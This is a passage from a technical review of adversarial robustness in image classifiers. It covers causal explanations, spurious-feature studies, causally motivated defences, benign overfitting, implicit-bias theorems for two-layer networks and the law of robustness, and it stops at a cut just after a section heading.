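$$\big|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\big| \le \gamma(\delta),$$

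where $v_i$ is the value of a variable and $\mathrm{pa}_i$ the values of its direct causes. The error bound $\gamma$ is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows linearly while $\delta$ is small. The proof works by gradually changing the mixture of interventions until the best decision switches. The mixtures at which it switches reveal the probabilities in the network. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which is true of classification, and that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves.

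Richens and Everitt say that interventions can represent the shifts involved in adversarial robustness, but their theorem doesn't show that a classifier needs a causal model to resist small perturbations. The theorem requires competence under interventions on every variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and robustness to pixel changes of 8/255 is a much weaker condition. The proof also identifies causal structure using changes in the best decision, and small perturbations don't change the right answer, so a classifier's robustness to them provides no such information. Finally, an ordinary attack isn't a local intervention, because the change to each pixel depends on the other pixels and on the label.

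A converse theorem, which is more favorable to the causal view, shows that an agent with an accurate enough causal model can find a good policy for any known shift of this general kind. For photographs, this would take an accurate model of how objects, light and cameras produce pixels. The theorem doesn't settle whether a rough separation of objects from backgrounds would help.

### Robust models that rely more on backgrounds

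Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training, which makes models less brittle, often increases their reliance on non-causes. If that reliance makes models brittle, we might expect the training to reduce it.

They began with linear regression, where the target depends only on "core" features and "spurious" features merely correlate with those. For an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm, the average loss of a model with weights $\theta$ is

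$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the average squared error without an attack, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. The attacker's contribution depends on the size of the weights, $\|\theta\|_q$, and a model can often reduce this by spreading its weights over more features.

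If a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value, a model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or ½ on each, and make the same predictions on clean data. Splitting the weight reduces $\|\theta\|_q$ from 1 to 0.71 against an $L_2$ attack, and from 1 to 0.5 against an $L_1$ attack. Against an $L_\infty$ attack it stays at 1, because the attacker can change both features by the full amount. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of ⅓ on the spurious feature alone gives the same predictions and reduces $\|\theta\|_q$ to ⅓. An $L_\infty$ attack therefore favours spurious features only when they vary on a larger scale than the core ones.

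Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and on related datasets. One test measured how much accuracy fell when an object appeared against a background from a random class instead of its own. Nine of the ten networks trained against $L_2$ attacks lost more accuracy than the standard networks, as did five of the ten trained against $L_\infty$ attacks. One $L_2$-trained network lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for its standard counterpart. Another task was to tell land birds from water birds in images where the background usually matches the bird. When it did not match, all ten $L_2$ networks and six of the ten $L_\infty$ networks lost more accuracy than standard networks.

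They also added a spurious feature on purpose, giving most CIFAR-10 images from five of the classes a slight red tint and most images from the other five a slight green one. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the higher the accuracy under attack, as long as the test images followed the same rule. Replacing an uninformative tint with the most reliable one raised accuracy up to four times as much under attack as on clean images. The setting is contrived, but it is a counterexample to the claim that spurious correlations always make a model easier to attack.

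A defender of the causal view can reply that backgrounds and tints are the wrong kind of correlate, and Moayeri and colleagues accept that the correlates they studied may differ from those that earlier researchers blamed. This reply saves the view by limiting it to correlates that small perturbations can reverse. But then fragility explains why the attack succeeds, and it would equally well explain a successful attack on a pattern like the hairline fracture.

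The effect of adversarial perturbations on a model's reliance on spurious features also depends on the data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied a simplified version of adversarial training, in which one linear classifier supplies the perturbations and a second learns from the perturbed data. $L_\infty$ perturbations usually reduced reliance on the spurious feature when it matched the label only moderately often. When it matched nearly always, they reduced reliance only if the core feature was easier to learn. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data, including with ordinary adversarial training.

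Networks may learn better from larger, more realistic edits. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) applied learning from perturbations to counterfactual images, which change a classifier's answer while still looking like plausible data. Networks trained on these images relied much less on spurious correlations than networks trained on adversarial perturbations.

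### Results of causally motivated training

Several groups have built causal ideas into defences and tested them. The figures below are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that rewards a network for giving similar outputs on clean and attacked images.

| Causal method | Starting point | Without the causal part | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
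| CausalAdv | Adversarial training | 49.58% | 51.56% |
| CausalAdv | TRADES | 52.46% | 54.09% |
| HICAT | Inverse adversarial training | 52.17% | 54.56% |
| CausalDiff | Purification and a standard classifier | 74.61% | 83.01% |

CausalAdv, the method of Zhang, Gong and colleagues, estimates style from the part of a network's internal representation that its main prediction does not use. A second classifier learns to predict the label from this estimate on both clean and attacked images, to keep the association between style and label steady under attack. Without the second classifier, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training. The gain of about two points is real but small compared with the 60 points that separated adversarial from standard training in Crawford and colleagues' experiment. On a smaller network, the method also reduced accuracy on clean images from 83.6% to 80.4%.

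In *CausalDiff*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) retested two versions of CausalAdv under the same attack and measured much lower accuracies, 8.76% and 24.36%. One of the retested networks had a clean accuracy of only 70.2%, well below that of the smaller network in the original paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced a more recent method, HICAT, in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*. They started from a method that also trains on "inverse" adversarial examples, images changed to make the network more confident in the right answer, and noticed that these changes drew the network's attention towards the background. HICAT estimates the background's contribution to the output and subtracts some of it, by an amount that varies from image to image. It scored 54.56%, compared with 50.67% to 53.10%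 for seven other methods with the same network and training schedule. With 200,000 artificially generated training images it reached 61.32%, almost the same as the 61.38% an earlier method reached with 100 million.

The best of the seven rival methods was the group's own earlier one, which subtracts the background completely. Removing backgrounds from ImageNet photographs reduced accuracy considerably for some classes, but made little difference or helped for others. Backgrounds can be useful evidence. For example, a snowplough is easier to recognise in snow, which counts against a simple rule that models should ignore everything outside the object.

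It is also doubtful that HICAT measures causes. It scores a background by comparing a network's confidence in the correct class on the full image with its confidence after noise has replaced the object. If the object adds any confidence, the score is close to +1, which Luo and colleagues interpret as a sign that the background is supportive or neutral. But an object can add confidence whether its background is helpful, irrelevant or misleading. The gain in robustness may be real even if the causal explanation for it is wrong.

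Gains of this size are also not unusual for changes that have nothing to do with causes. On ImageNet at 4/255, HICAT raised robust accuracy from 41.70% to 42.85%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares published robust classifiers with various architectures and training methods, and their scores under the same attack and budget range from 38.8% to at least 53.6%.

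CausalDiff would be the best evidence for the causal view if its figures hold up, because it doesn't use adversarial training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures, to build each image from two codes, one for what determines the class and one for everything else, such as background and fur colour. To classify an image, the system first "purifies" it by moving it towards images to which the generator assigns a high probability. It then searches for the two codes that best reproduce the purified image, and predicts the class from the first code alone. Without purification it scored 69.14%, close to the 70.90% of the best adversarially trained network in the same comparison.

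Zhang, Chen and colleagues used artificial data with a known causal structure to isolate the effect of using separate codes for causes of the label and for other factors. Under a strong attack, a model with separate codes kept at least 71.8% accuracy, and one with a single shared code kept 61.4%. An ordinary classifier fell to 0% under a much weaker attack. Most of the benefit on this data therefore came from modelling how the data arise, and a smaller part came from separating the codes. However, they generated the data by the same process that their model assumes, which favours their model.

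Diffusion-based defences are also hard to test. Their randomness and many computing steps make it difficult for an attacker to calculate useful gradients, so a weak attack can make the defence look strong. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the robust accuracy of diffusion-based purification fell to 16.8% in a test that controlled the randomness. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) also reports that purification defences are especially vulnerable to attacks with accurate gradients. These findings concern purification in general, and CausalDiff's 83.01% needs the same kind of test before it can be treated as strong evidence.

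### Useful artefacts

Buckner disputes the causal view that relying on mere correlates is a mistake. He says people debating adversarial examples have assumed that a pattern must be either noise, which a good model ignores, or signal, which belongs to the thing itself. Engineers recognise a third kind, the artefact, which arises from the interaction between the world and the instrument that records it.

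The fact that people cannot see a fragile pattern used by a network doesn't show whether the pattern is an artefact or a real property. Such patterns might be artefacts of the way a network processes images and still carry information about what is in them. A lens flare, for example, gets its shape partly from the lens, but it also reveals the position and strength of a light source. Someone who understands flares can use them to locate the sun, and goes wrong only by mistaking them for objects in the scene. The patterns might instead be real properties that people cannot perceive, just as some birds see colour contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to a human.

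Buckner is mainly concerned with science. The first version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed the leading earlier models on 40 of 43 test proteins, and Buckner speculates that such systems use complex patterns spread across the whole protein that no person could grasp. Discarding those patterns because they are unfamiliar could throw away knowledge. He proposes instead that scientists trace which design choices produce which patterns, check whether very different models find the same ones, and test the patterns by changing them. If changing a pattern lets scientists produce a chosen protein shape, the pattern is probably not a mere artefact.

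This intervention test checks whether changing the pattern changes the thing itself, not whether it changes the label a person would give. Painting a lens flare onto a photograph does not move the sun, so a flare fails the test. Using flares to find the sun is still sensible as long as nobody is painting them. Whether relying on a correlate is an error therefore depends on the use. It may be the best available method for predicting proteins that no one has tampered with, but it is a weakness when reading road signs that someone may have altered, whether the pattern is an artefact or a real property that people cannot see.

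Buckner suggests that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial image really depicts, so it is unclear whether the person or the network is right. This is plausible for images generated from scratch, but much less so for a slightly altered photograph of a dog, because the original photograph was of a real dog.

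## The view that overparameterised training produces brittle models

Some researchers attribute brittleness to the spare capacity of modern networks, whereas the causal view attributes it to what a model learns from its data. Supporters of the capacity view make two arguments. The first is that an overparameterised network fits even wrongly labelled examples, which requires bending its decision boundary around them. The second is that, even when every label is right, gradient descent tends to find a fragile solution although robust ones also fit the data.

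### Bending the boundary around wrong labels

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed a problem with an obvious robust solution. The task is to tell whether an image the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph is black or white. Every pixel is −1 in a black image and +1 in a white one, plus random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Checking whether the average pixel is above zero identifies the colour of every image correctly, even after an attacker moves every pixel by almost 0.9.

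Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after only one pass through the data. Nakkiran argues that the network learns the correct boundary early, and that fitting the wrong labels afterwards requires a high Lipschitz constant, meaning that the output can change a great deal over a short distance. Both kinds of noise are necessary. Without wrong labels, the correct boundary would fit all the data, and without pixel noise, all the white images would be identical, so no function could give them different labels.

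Fitting wrong labels need not reduce clean accuracy much, a phenomenon known as benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that it can still make any classifier vulnerable, whatever its design. Suppose that most of the data lie in $N$ balls of radius $\rho$, that each ball contains points of only one true class, and that each has a probability of at least $c_2/N$. If each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, and the number of training examples $m$ satisfies

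$$m \ge \frac{N}{\eta\, c_2}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every ball contains a mislabelled training example. Two points in the same ball are at most $2\rho$ apart. An attacker with that budget can therefore move any image in the ball onto the mislabelled example, where a classifier that fits the training data gives the wrong answer.

Nakkiran's squares form two balls of radius 0.1, each containing half the data, so 106 training images are enough for 99% confidence. The theorem then guarantees vulnerability at 0.2 per pixel, but Nakkiran's network failed at a twentieth of that. Fitting the wrong labels would reduce any classifier's robustness from 0.9 to 0.2, so the rest of the loss must come from the way this network fitted them. In an extreme case from Sanyal and colleagues' paper, a classifier could meet the theorem's conditions and still be right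 everywhere except exactly on the mislabelled training images, so an attacker could fool it only by reproducing one of those images exactly.

Sanyal and colleagues also tested the idea on networks, using 4,000 noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, with some of the labels flipped. When the copies were almost identical, the network could not fit the flipped labels, and it stayed accurate both with and without an attack. With noisier copies, it fitted all the flipped labels. At one noise level, clean accuracy stayed almost perfect over a range of label error rates while the error under attack rose steeply. In plots of the network's internal representations, most of the successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images. There were far fewer successful adversarial examples at iteration 20, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, than at iteration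 160, when it had also fitted the flipped ones.

Later work refined the theory. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) gives a stronger guarantee of vulnerability for large samples, and reports that naturally occurring label errors do less harm than uniformly random ones. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that overfitting to noise can make the error under attack grow very large even when the true function is robust.

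If fitting wrong labels causes brittleness, adversarial training should avoid fitting them. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Standard training fitted all of the labels. Adversarial training left 997 images unfitted, and 994 of these had random labels, which fits the prediction. But about 8,100 of the 9,000 random labels must have been wrong, since about a tenth would be right by chance, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

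Adversarial training also fails to fit some unusual but correctly labelled images, such as those of a rare kind of cat. Sanyal and colleagues think this partly explains why it lowers accuracy on clean test images, since the test set contains similar rare images. On CIFAR-10, training against $L_2$ perturbations of size 1 lowered accuracy on the clean training images from 99.98% to 86.0%, and on the test images from 95.3% to 81.6%. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy to the loss of useful but fragile features, and both explanations could be partly right.

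Wrong labels cannot explain most of ordinary networks' brittleness. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but concluded that removing them would not be enough to make a network robust. When they trained networks on simple two-dimensional data with perfect labels, the networks still learned boundaries that were too simple to be robust and passed close to many of the points.

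### Large margins and small weights

Why would training choose such a boundary? The best-developed answers concern two-layer networks of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{j} v_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

which predict one of two classes by the sign of $f(x)$. Each term in the sum is a neuron. The function $\max(0, \cdot)$, called a ReLU, switches the neuron off wherever the expression inside it is negative.

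With the usual losses, training such a network doesn't stop once every example is on the correct side. Making all the weights larger makes the scores larger and the loss smaller, so the weights keep growing, and only their proportions affect the predictions. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, proved that these proportions approach a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

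Training tends towards small weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Researchers call this a bias towards large margins. The proof assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It guarantees only that training tends towards a stationary point, which may not be the solution with the smallest weights.

A large margin makes a linear classifier robust. The distance from an example to the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, so the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. In a network with several neurons, the smallest weights that meet this condition can leave the boundary closer to the examples than larger weights would.

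Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate the conflict with $d$ training examples in $d$ dimensions. Each example has length $\sqrt d$ and points along its own axis, and half of the examples are in each class. Two networks, each with one neuron per example, give every example a score of exactly 1 on the correct side:

| | Network with biases | Network without biases |
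|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron $j$ | $2x_j/d$ | $x_j/d$ |
| Bias of neuron $j$ | −1 | 0 |
| Value inside the ReLU for other examples | −1 | 0 |
| Perturbation that flips the answer | $\sqrt d/2$ | $2\sqrt 2$ |

In the network with biases, every neuron but one is firmly off at each example, so a small perturbation affects only one neuron. The network without biases has smaller weights, so the margin objective favours it, but at each example all but one of its neurons are exactly at the point of switching on. An attacker can add $4/d$ times the sum of all examples of the opposite class, which raises the output of $d/2$ neurons from 0 to $4/d$ each. This subtracts 2 from the score, changing it from 1 to −1. In 3,072 dimensions, this perturbation has length 2.8, compared with 27.7 for the network with biases.

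Vardi and colleagues proved a general version for training examples that are nearly at right angles to one another. If both classes are well represented, a sufficiently wide network can resist perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. But at any width, every stationary point of the margin problem is vulnerable to a single perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of examples. Adding or subtracting it flips the network's answer on every training example.

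The theorem applies only to small datasets, with roughly $\sqrt d$ examples if they are random, and it concerns attacks on the training examples. In experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ random examples, a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ still flipped the answer on at least 92% of them. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons barely changed the size of the perturbation required.

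### Clustered data

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new test inputs and much larger training sets. Its data form $k$ clusters, each belonging to one of the two classes, and every label is correct. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to one another, and the points are normally distributed around them. The training set must contain at least $k \ln^2 d$ examples, so that it almost certainly includes some from every cluster.

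They proved that a robust network exists in this setting. It has one neuron per cluster, each with a negative bias that keeps it off for the other clusters, and an attacker needs a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$ to flip its answer. They also proved that gradient flow converges to networks that classify almost all new inputs correctly, however many parameters the networks have. But a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips these networks' answers on almost all inputs, provided both classes contain a substantial share of the clusters. With 100 clusters, that perturbation is about $\sqrt d/10$, ignoring constant factors.

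The perturbation is a multiple of the sum of the cluster centres, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. Only the perturbation's sign depends on the input, and it doesn't depend on the particular network, so the same perturbation, up to sign, works on all inputs and transfers between all the two-layer networks that training could reach.

Frei and colleagues compare these networks with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Nearest neighbour also fits the training data perfectly, but when the clusters are tight, an attacker needs a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$ to fool it. The trained networks' fragility here therefore doesn't come from fitting every label.

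### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied networks trained on clustered data by ordinary gradient descent from very small random weights, with cluster centres exactly at right angles. Some neurons add to the score and the others subtract from it. At each step, a neuron that adds to the score moves towards the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones. Examples with lower scores have higher losses and cause larger updates, which helps even out the influence of the clusters. Li and colleagues proved that the neurons that add to the score all end up pointing along the average of all the positive cluster centres, and those that subtract from it along the average of the negative ones, so the network never learns to tell apart the clusters within a class.

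An example with ten clusters, five in each class, shows why averages are fragile. After rescaling, the network is approximately

$$f(x) = \max\Big(0, \tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mu_j \cdot x\Big) - \max\Big(0, \tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j=6}^{10}\mu_j \cdot x\Big),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$. An input at $\mu_1$ has a score of 1. The attacker subtracts $t$ times every positive centre and adds $t$ times every negative one. The first term falls to $1 - 5t$ and the second takes away another $5t$, so the score reaches zero at $t = 0.1$. This perturbation has length $0.1\sqrt{10d}$, or about $0.32\sqrt d$, although $\mu_1$ is $1.41\sqrt d$ from the nearest centre of the other class. The attacker gains by making a small change along all ten directions at once. A network with a separate neuron for each cluster, each off for the other clusters, would ignore most of these changes.

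Finer labels can prevent the averaging. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict each input's cluster instead of its class, then added up the probabilities for the clusters in each class. They proved that with this training each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre, and that the resulting two-class classifier resists perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible up to a constant. Finer labels alone don't guarantee this robustness, since Li and colleagues also constructed a network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but is still fragile. Gradient descent doesn't produce that network, so its implicit bias favours robustness in this case.

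They then merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained ResNet18 networks with either two labels or ten. When both had to choose between the two groups, the network trained with ten labels was more robust. The same was true on MNIST, with the digits grouped into odd and even. Sanyal and colleagues had found something similar on CIFAR-100, whose 100 fine classes are grouped into broader ones: training on the fine labels reduced the error under attack at every budget they tried. But CIFAR-10 networks are normally trained with ten labels, and the accuracy of Crawford and colleagues' standard network, which had ten, still fell to 0.7%. Finer labels help, but if averaging causes brittleness, the usual labels are not fine enough to prevent it.

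### Changing the activation function

The tendency to average also depends on the network's design. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a function they call pReLU, which raises the ReLU's output to a power $p$ and divides by the length of the neuron's weights to the power $p-1$. For an input of length 1, this is the same as multiplying the ReLU's output by

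$$\cos^{\,p-1}(x, w),$$

where the cosine measures how closely the input and the neuron's weights point the same way. A neuron that points along the average of five perpendicular centres has a cosine of 0.45 with each of them. With $p = 3$, its response to each centre is therefore only a fifth of what it would be with a ReLU. A neuron aligned with a single centre loses nothing.

Min and Vidal argued that this changes which directions attract neurons early in training, when the weights are still small and mostly change direction rather than size. With a ReLU, all the clusters that activate a neuron pull on it equally, so it turns towards their average. With $p \ge 3$, the clusters closest to the neuron's direction pull hardest, so it turns towards one of them. Min and Vidal conjectured that this difference would persist through full training, and Li and colleagues later proved the ReLU part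 under slightly different conditions.

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the other part for $p > 2$. The cluster centres are orthogonal and have length 1, so they are $\sqrt 2$ apart, and no classifier can resist perturbations of half that distance, about 0.71. Min and Vidal proved that if the clusters are tight enough, gradient flow trains a pReLU network to resist perturbations arbitrarily close to this limit without any adversarial examples. The proof assumes a squared loss and small starting weights balanced between the two layers.

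The benefit extends beyond data that meet these conditions. In the 2024 experiments on odd and even digits, larger values of $p$ made networks more robust and slightly improved their clean accuracy. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the proved mechanism cannot be the whole reason. The pReLU networks' internal representations were more varied than the ReLU network's, and Min and Vidal suspect this variety explains the gain.

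### Parameter count or training algorithm

The results for clustered data are evidence against blaming brittleness on the number of parameters. The theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues hold at any width, and the robust networks they construct can be as large as the fragile ones. In the 2025 experiments with twenty clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network and a linear classifier with about one parameter per dimension were all fragile. A pReLU network was nearly as robust as possible. With surplus parameters, both robust and fragile solutions are available, and the loss, the activation function and the algorithm determine which one training reaches. Some theorems suggest that robust fitting requires many parameters, but Frei and colleagues conclude that even if a network has enough parameters, training may not find the robust solution.

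Capacity matters more to the argument about wrong labels, because a model that cannot fit them does not have to distort its decision boundary around them. But Nakkiran's network was robust after one pass through the training data and no longer robust after twenty. Its number of parameters had not changed, so prolonged training causes the damage that capacity makes possible.

The choice of algorithm still matters when the training includes attacks. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of writing a linear classifier, one with ordinary weights and one in which each weight is a difference of two squares. Both can represent the same functions, but under adversarial training against $L_\infty$ attacks, gradient descent led them to different solutions, and on some data the version with squares was much more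 robust on new examples. In deep networks, Tsilivis and colleagues found evidence that the choice of algorithm matters more as the perturbations grow.

Even a bias towards robust solutions may take too long to have an effect. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a two-neuron network trained on two points, −1 and 1. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards the most robust position, halfway between the points, but its distance from that position typically shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. At that rate, the distance after a million steps is still about half what it was after a thousand. Longer training slowly improves robustness here because the labels are correct, whereas with Nakkiran's wrong labels it destroyed robustness the network already had. Smorodinsky and colleagues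 expect larger networks to be no faster, but they have not proved it.

All these proofs concern shallow networks and highly idealised data. Li and colleagues assume that the number of dimensions grows at least as fast as $k^{10}$, which for ten clusters would mean ten billion dimensions if the constant were 1. They observed averaging with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions, so the condition is probably much stricter than it needs to be. On CIFAR-10 they found the same pattern in the last two layers of a deep network, but they trained only those layers and took the features from a network that was already trained.

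The perturbations in these theorems also appear larger than those that fool real image classifiers. In 3,072 dimensions, the assumptions of Frei and colleagues allow at most about 300 clusters. With that many clusters, the perturbation would be roughly 6% of the length of a typical input, again ignoring constants. Ilyas and colleagues' standard network fell to 4.5% accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 0.25, which is about 1% of the length of a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image. The comparison is crude because photographs don't form perpendicular clusters, but it suggests that the averaging these theorems describe explains only part of the brittleness of real image classifiers.

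## The view that robustness needs more parameters, not fewer

In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that a model needs far more parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly than just to fit them. A model that fits the labels with too few parameters for a smooth fit must therefore have a high Lipschitz constant. This favors larger models, whereas Nakkiran's example seems to suggest that smaller networks would be safer, because his network became brittle by fitting wrong labels, which only a network with enough spare capacity can do. Bubeck and Sellke called their result a universal law of robustness because it covers almost any kind of model with adjustable parameters, not only neural networks.

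### The law

The theorem concerns $n$ training examples with inputs in $d$ dimensions and labels between −1 and 1. The labels are noisy, meaning that the input doesn't fully determine the label. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label once the input is known, and no model can have an average squared error below $\sigma^2$ on new data. A model can do better than that on its training data, but only by fitting the noise. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives the law in this form: if a model $f$ with $p$ parameters has a training error at least $\varepsilon$ below the noise level, then, up to logarithmic factors,

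$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \varepsilon \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a margin of error, not a perturbation budget, and $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant. The theorem's inputs are scaled to a typical length of about 1, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 means the output changes by at most about 1 when the input moves by its own length. Fitting the noise takes only about $n$ parameters, but doing so while keeping the constant near 1 takes about $nd$.

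CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Ignoring $\varepsilon$ and other constants, the bound is about 9.6 for the network with 1.65 million parameters that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on random labels, about 3.9 for a model with 10 million parameters, and about 1 for one with 154 million.

These values are too low to explain how brittle real networks are. If a model's output is 1 and its Lipschitz constant is 3.9, an attacker must change the input by at least a quarter of its length to bring the output to 0. Ilyas and colleagues' standard network failed at about 1% of the length of a typical image, which on the same scale implies a constant of around 100. Under the law, a constant that high is unavoidable only for a model with about 15,000 parameters, and their ResNet-50 had more than a thousand times as many. The proved bound is even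 weaker, because Peter's version with explicit constants includes a factor of 1/512, which reduces the 3.9 to less than 0.01. The law is therefore more useful for showing how the required size grows with the data than for predicting how robust a particular network will be.

### Why a smooth fit takes so many parameters

The proof has three steps. First, each label can be written as $y_i = g(x_i) + z_i$, where $g(x_i)$ is the average label for that input and $z_i$ is the noise. A model can get its training error below the noise level by $\varepsilon$ only if its outputs correlate with the noise, so the average of $f(x_i)\,z_i$ must be at least of order $\varepsilon$.

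The second step considers a single function with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before anyone sees the data. The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that

$$\Pr\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

for some constant $c$. A smooth function of many variables is then nearly constant on typical inputs, since its output strays from the average by only about $L/\sqrt d$. With $L = 1$ and 3,072 dimensions, that is about 0.02. Such small variations are very unlikely to match the noise in $n$ labels by luck. Ignoring constants, the probability that they do is at most $\exp(-nd\varepsilon^2/L^2)$.

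The last step counts functions. Two settings of the parameters that are almost equal give almost the same function, so a model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ functions that really differ, again ignoring logarithms. The probability that any of them fits the noise is therefore at most

$$\exp\!\Big(p - \frac{nd\,\varepsilon^2}{L^2}\Big).$$

This is close to zero unless $p$ is at least about $nd\varepsilon^2/L^2$, and rearranging that condition gives the law.

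### The assumptions

The theorem applies only when the labels are noisy and the model fits the noise. With Peter's constants, applying it to 50,000 examples at 95% confidence requires a noise level of at least 0.69. In a two-class problem, that means more than a fifth of the labels are wrong. CIFAR-10 has some label errors, but far fewer than that.

Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere, but nobody knows how well it describes photographs. This matters because the factor $d$ depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption, and for arbitrary bounded data the bound becomes roughly $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/p}$. At 10 million parameters, this bound is at most 0.07, which is too small to place a useful limit on smoothness.

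Peter studied an intermediate case, in which large deviations are rare but not as rare as isoperimetry requires. The original bound then holds for models with up to roughly $61n$ parameters, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For larger models, the guaranteed bound weakens to about $8n\sqrt d/p$ on the same scale. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, it therefore stops ruling out a smooth fit at about 22 million parameters instead of 154 million.

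The relevant dimension may also be smaller than the number of pixel values. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, point out that if images lie on a lower-dimensional surface within pixel space, its dimension can replace $d$. If the surface had 100 dimensions, the threshold for CIFAR-10 would be 5 million parameters, which many ordinary networks exceed.

The law also applies only to networks whose weights are limited in size. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate it. For two-layer networks, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the restriction, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The proof covers ReLU networks. A two-layer network has about $d$ parameters per neuron, so a smooth fit needs about one neuron per training example.

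### From smooth scores to robust answers

A classifier's Lipschitz constant can be misleading. Multiplying all its scores by 100 multiplies the constant by 100 but changes none of its answers. von Berg and colleagues therefore replaced it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They proved that if a classifier's training error is at least $\varepsilon$ below the lowest error that any classifier of its kind can achieve on new data, its stability is at most of order

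$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}.$$

This assumes isoperimetry and at least as many parameters as examples. The average distance is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$ when $p$ is close to $n$, and it can be comparable to the length of the input only when $p$ is close to $nd$.

A model can resist attacks on its training examples and still be wrong on new ones. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between their law and error under attack on new data an open problem, and More, Das and colleagues (2026) worked on one part of it in *Does Order Matter*. Suppose a tenth of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, which gives a noise level of 0.36, and a model fits every training label exactly. If an attack can change the model's output by at most 0.1, its squared error on attacked training examples is at most 0.01, but its squared error on new examples is at least 0.36 even without an attack.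 The Lipschitz bound that More and colleagues derive for arbitrary data grows as $n^{1/d}$, which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so it hardly constrains image classifiers.

### Enough parameters may not be enough

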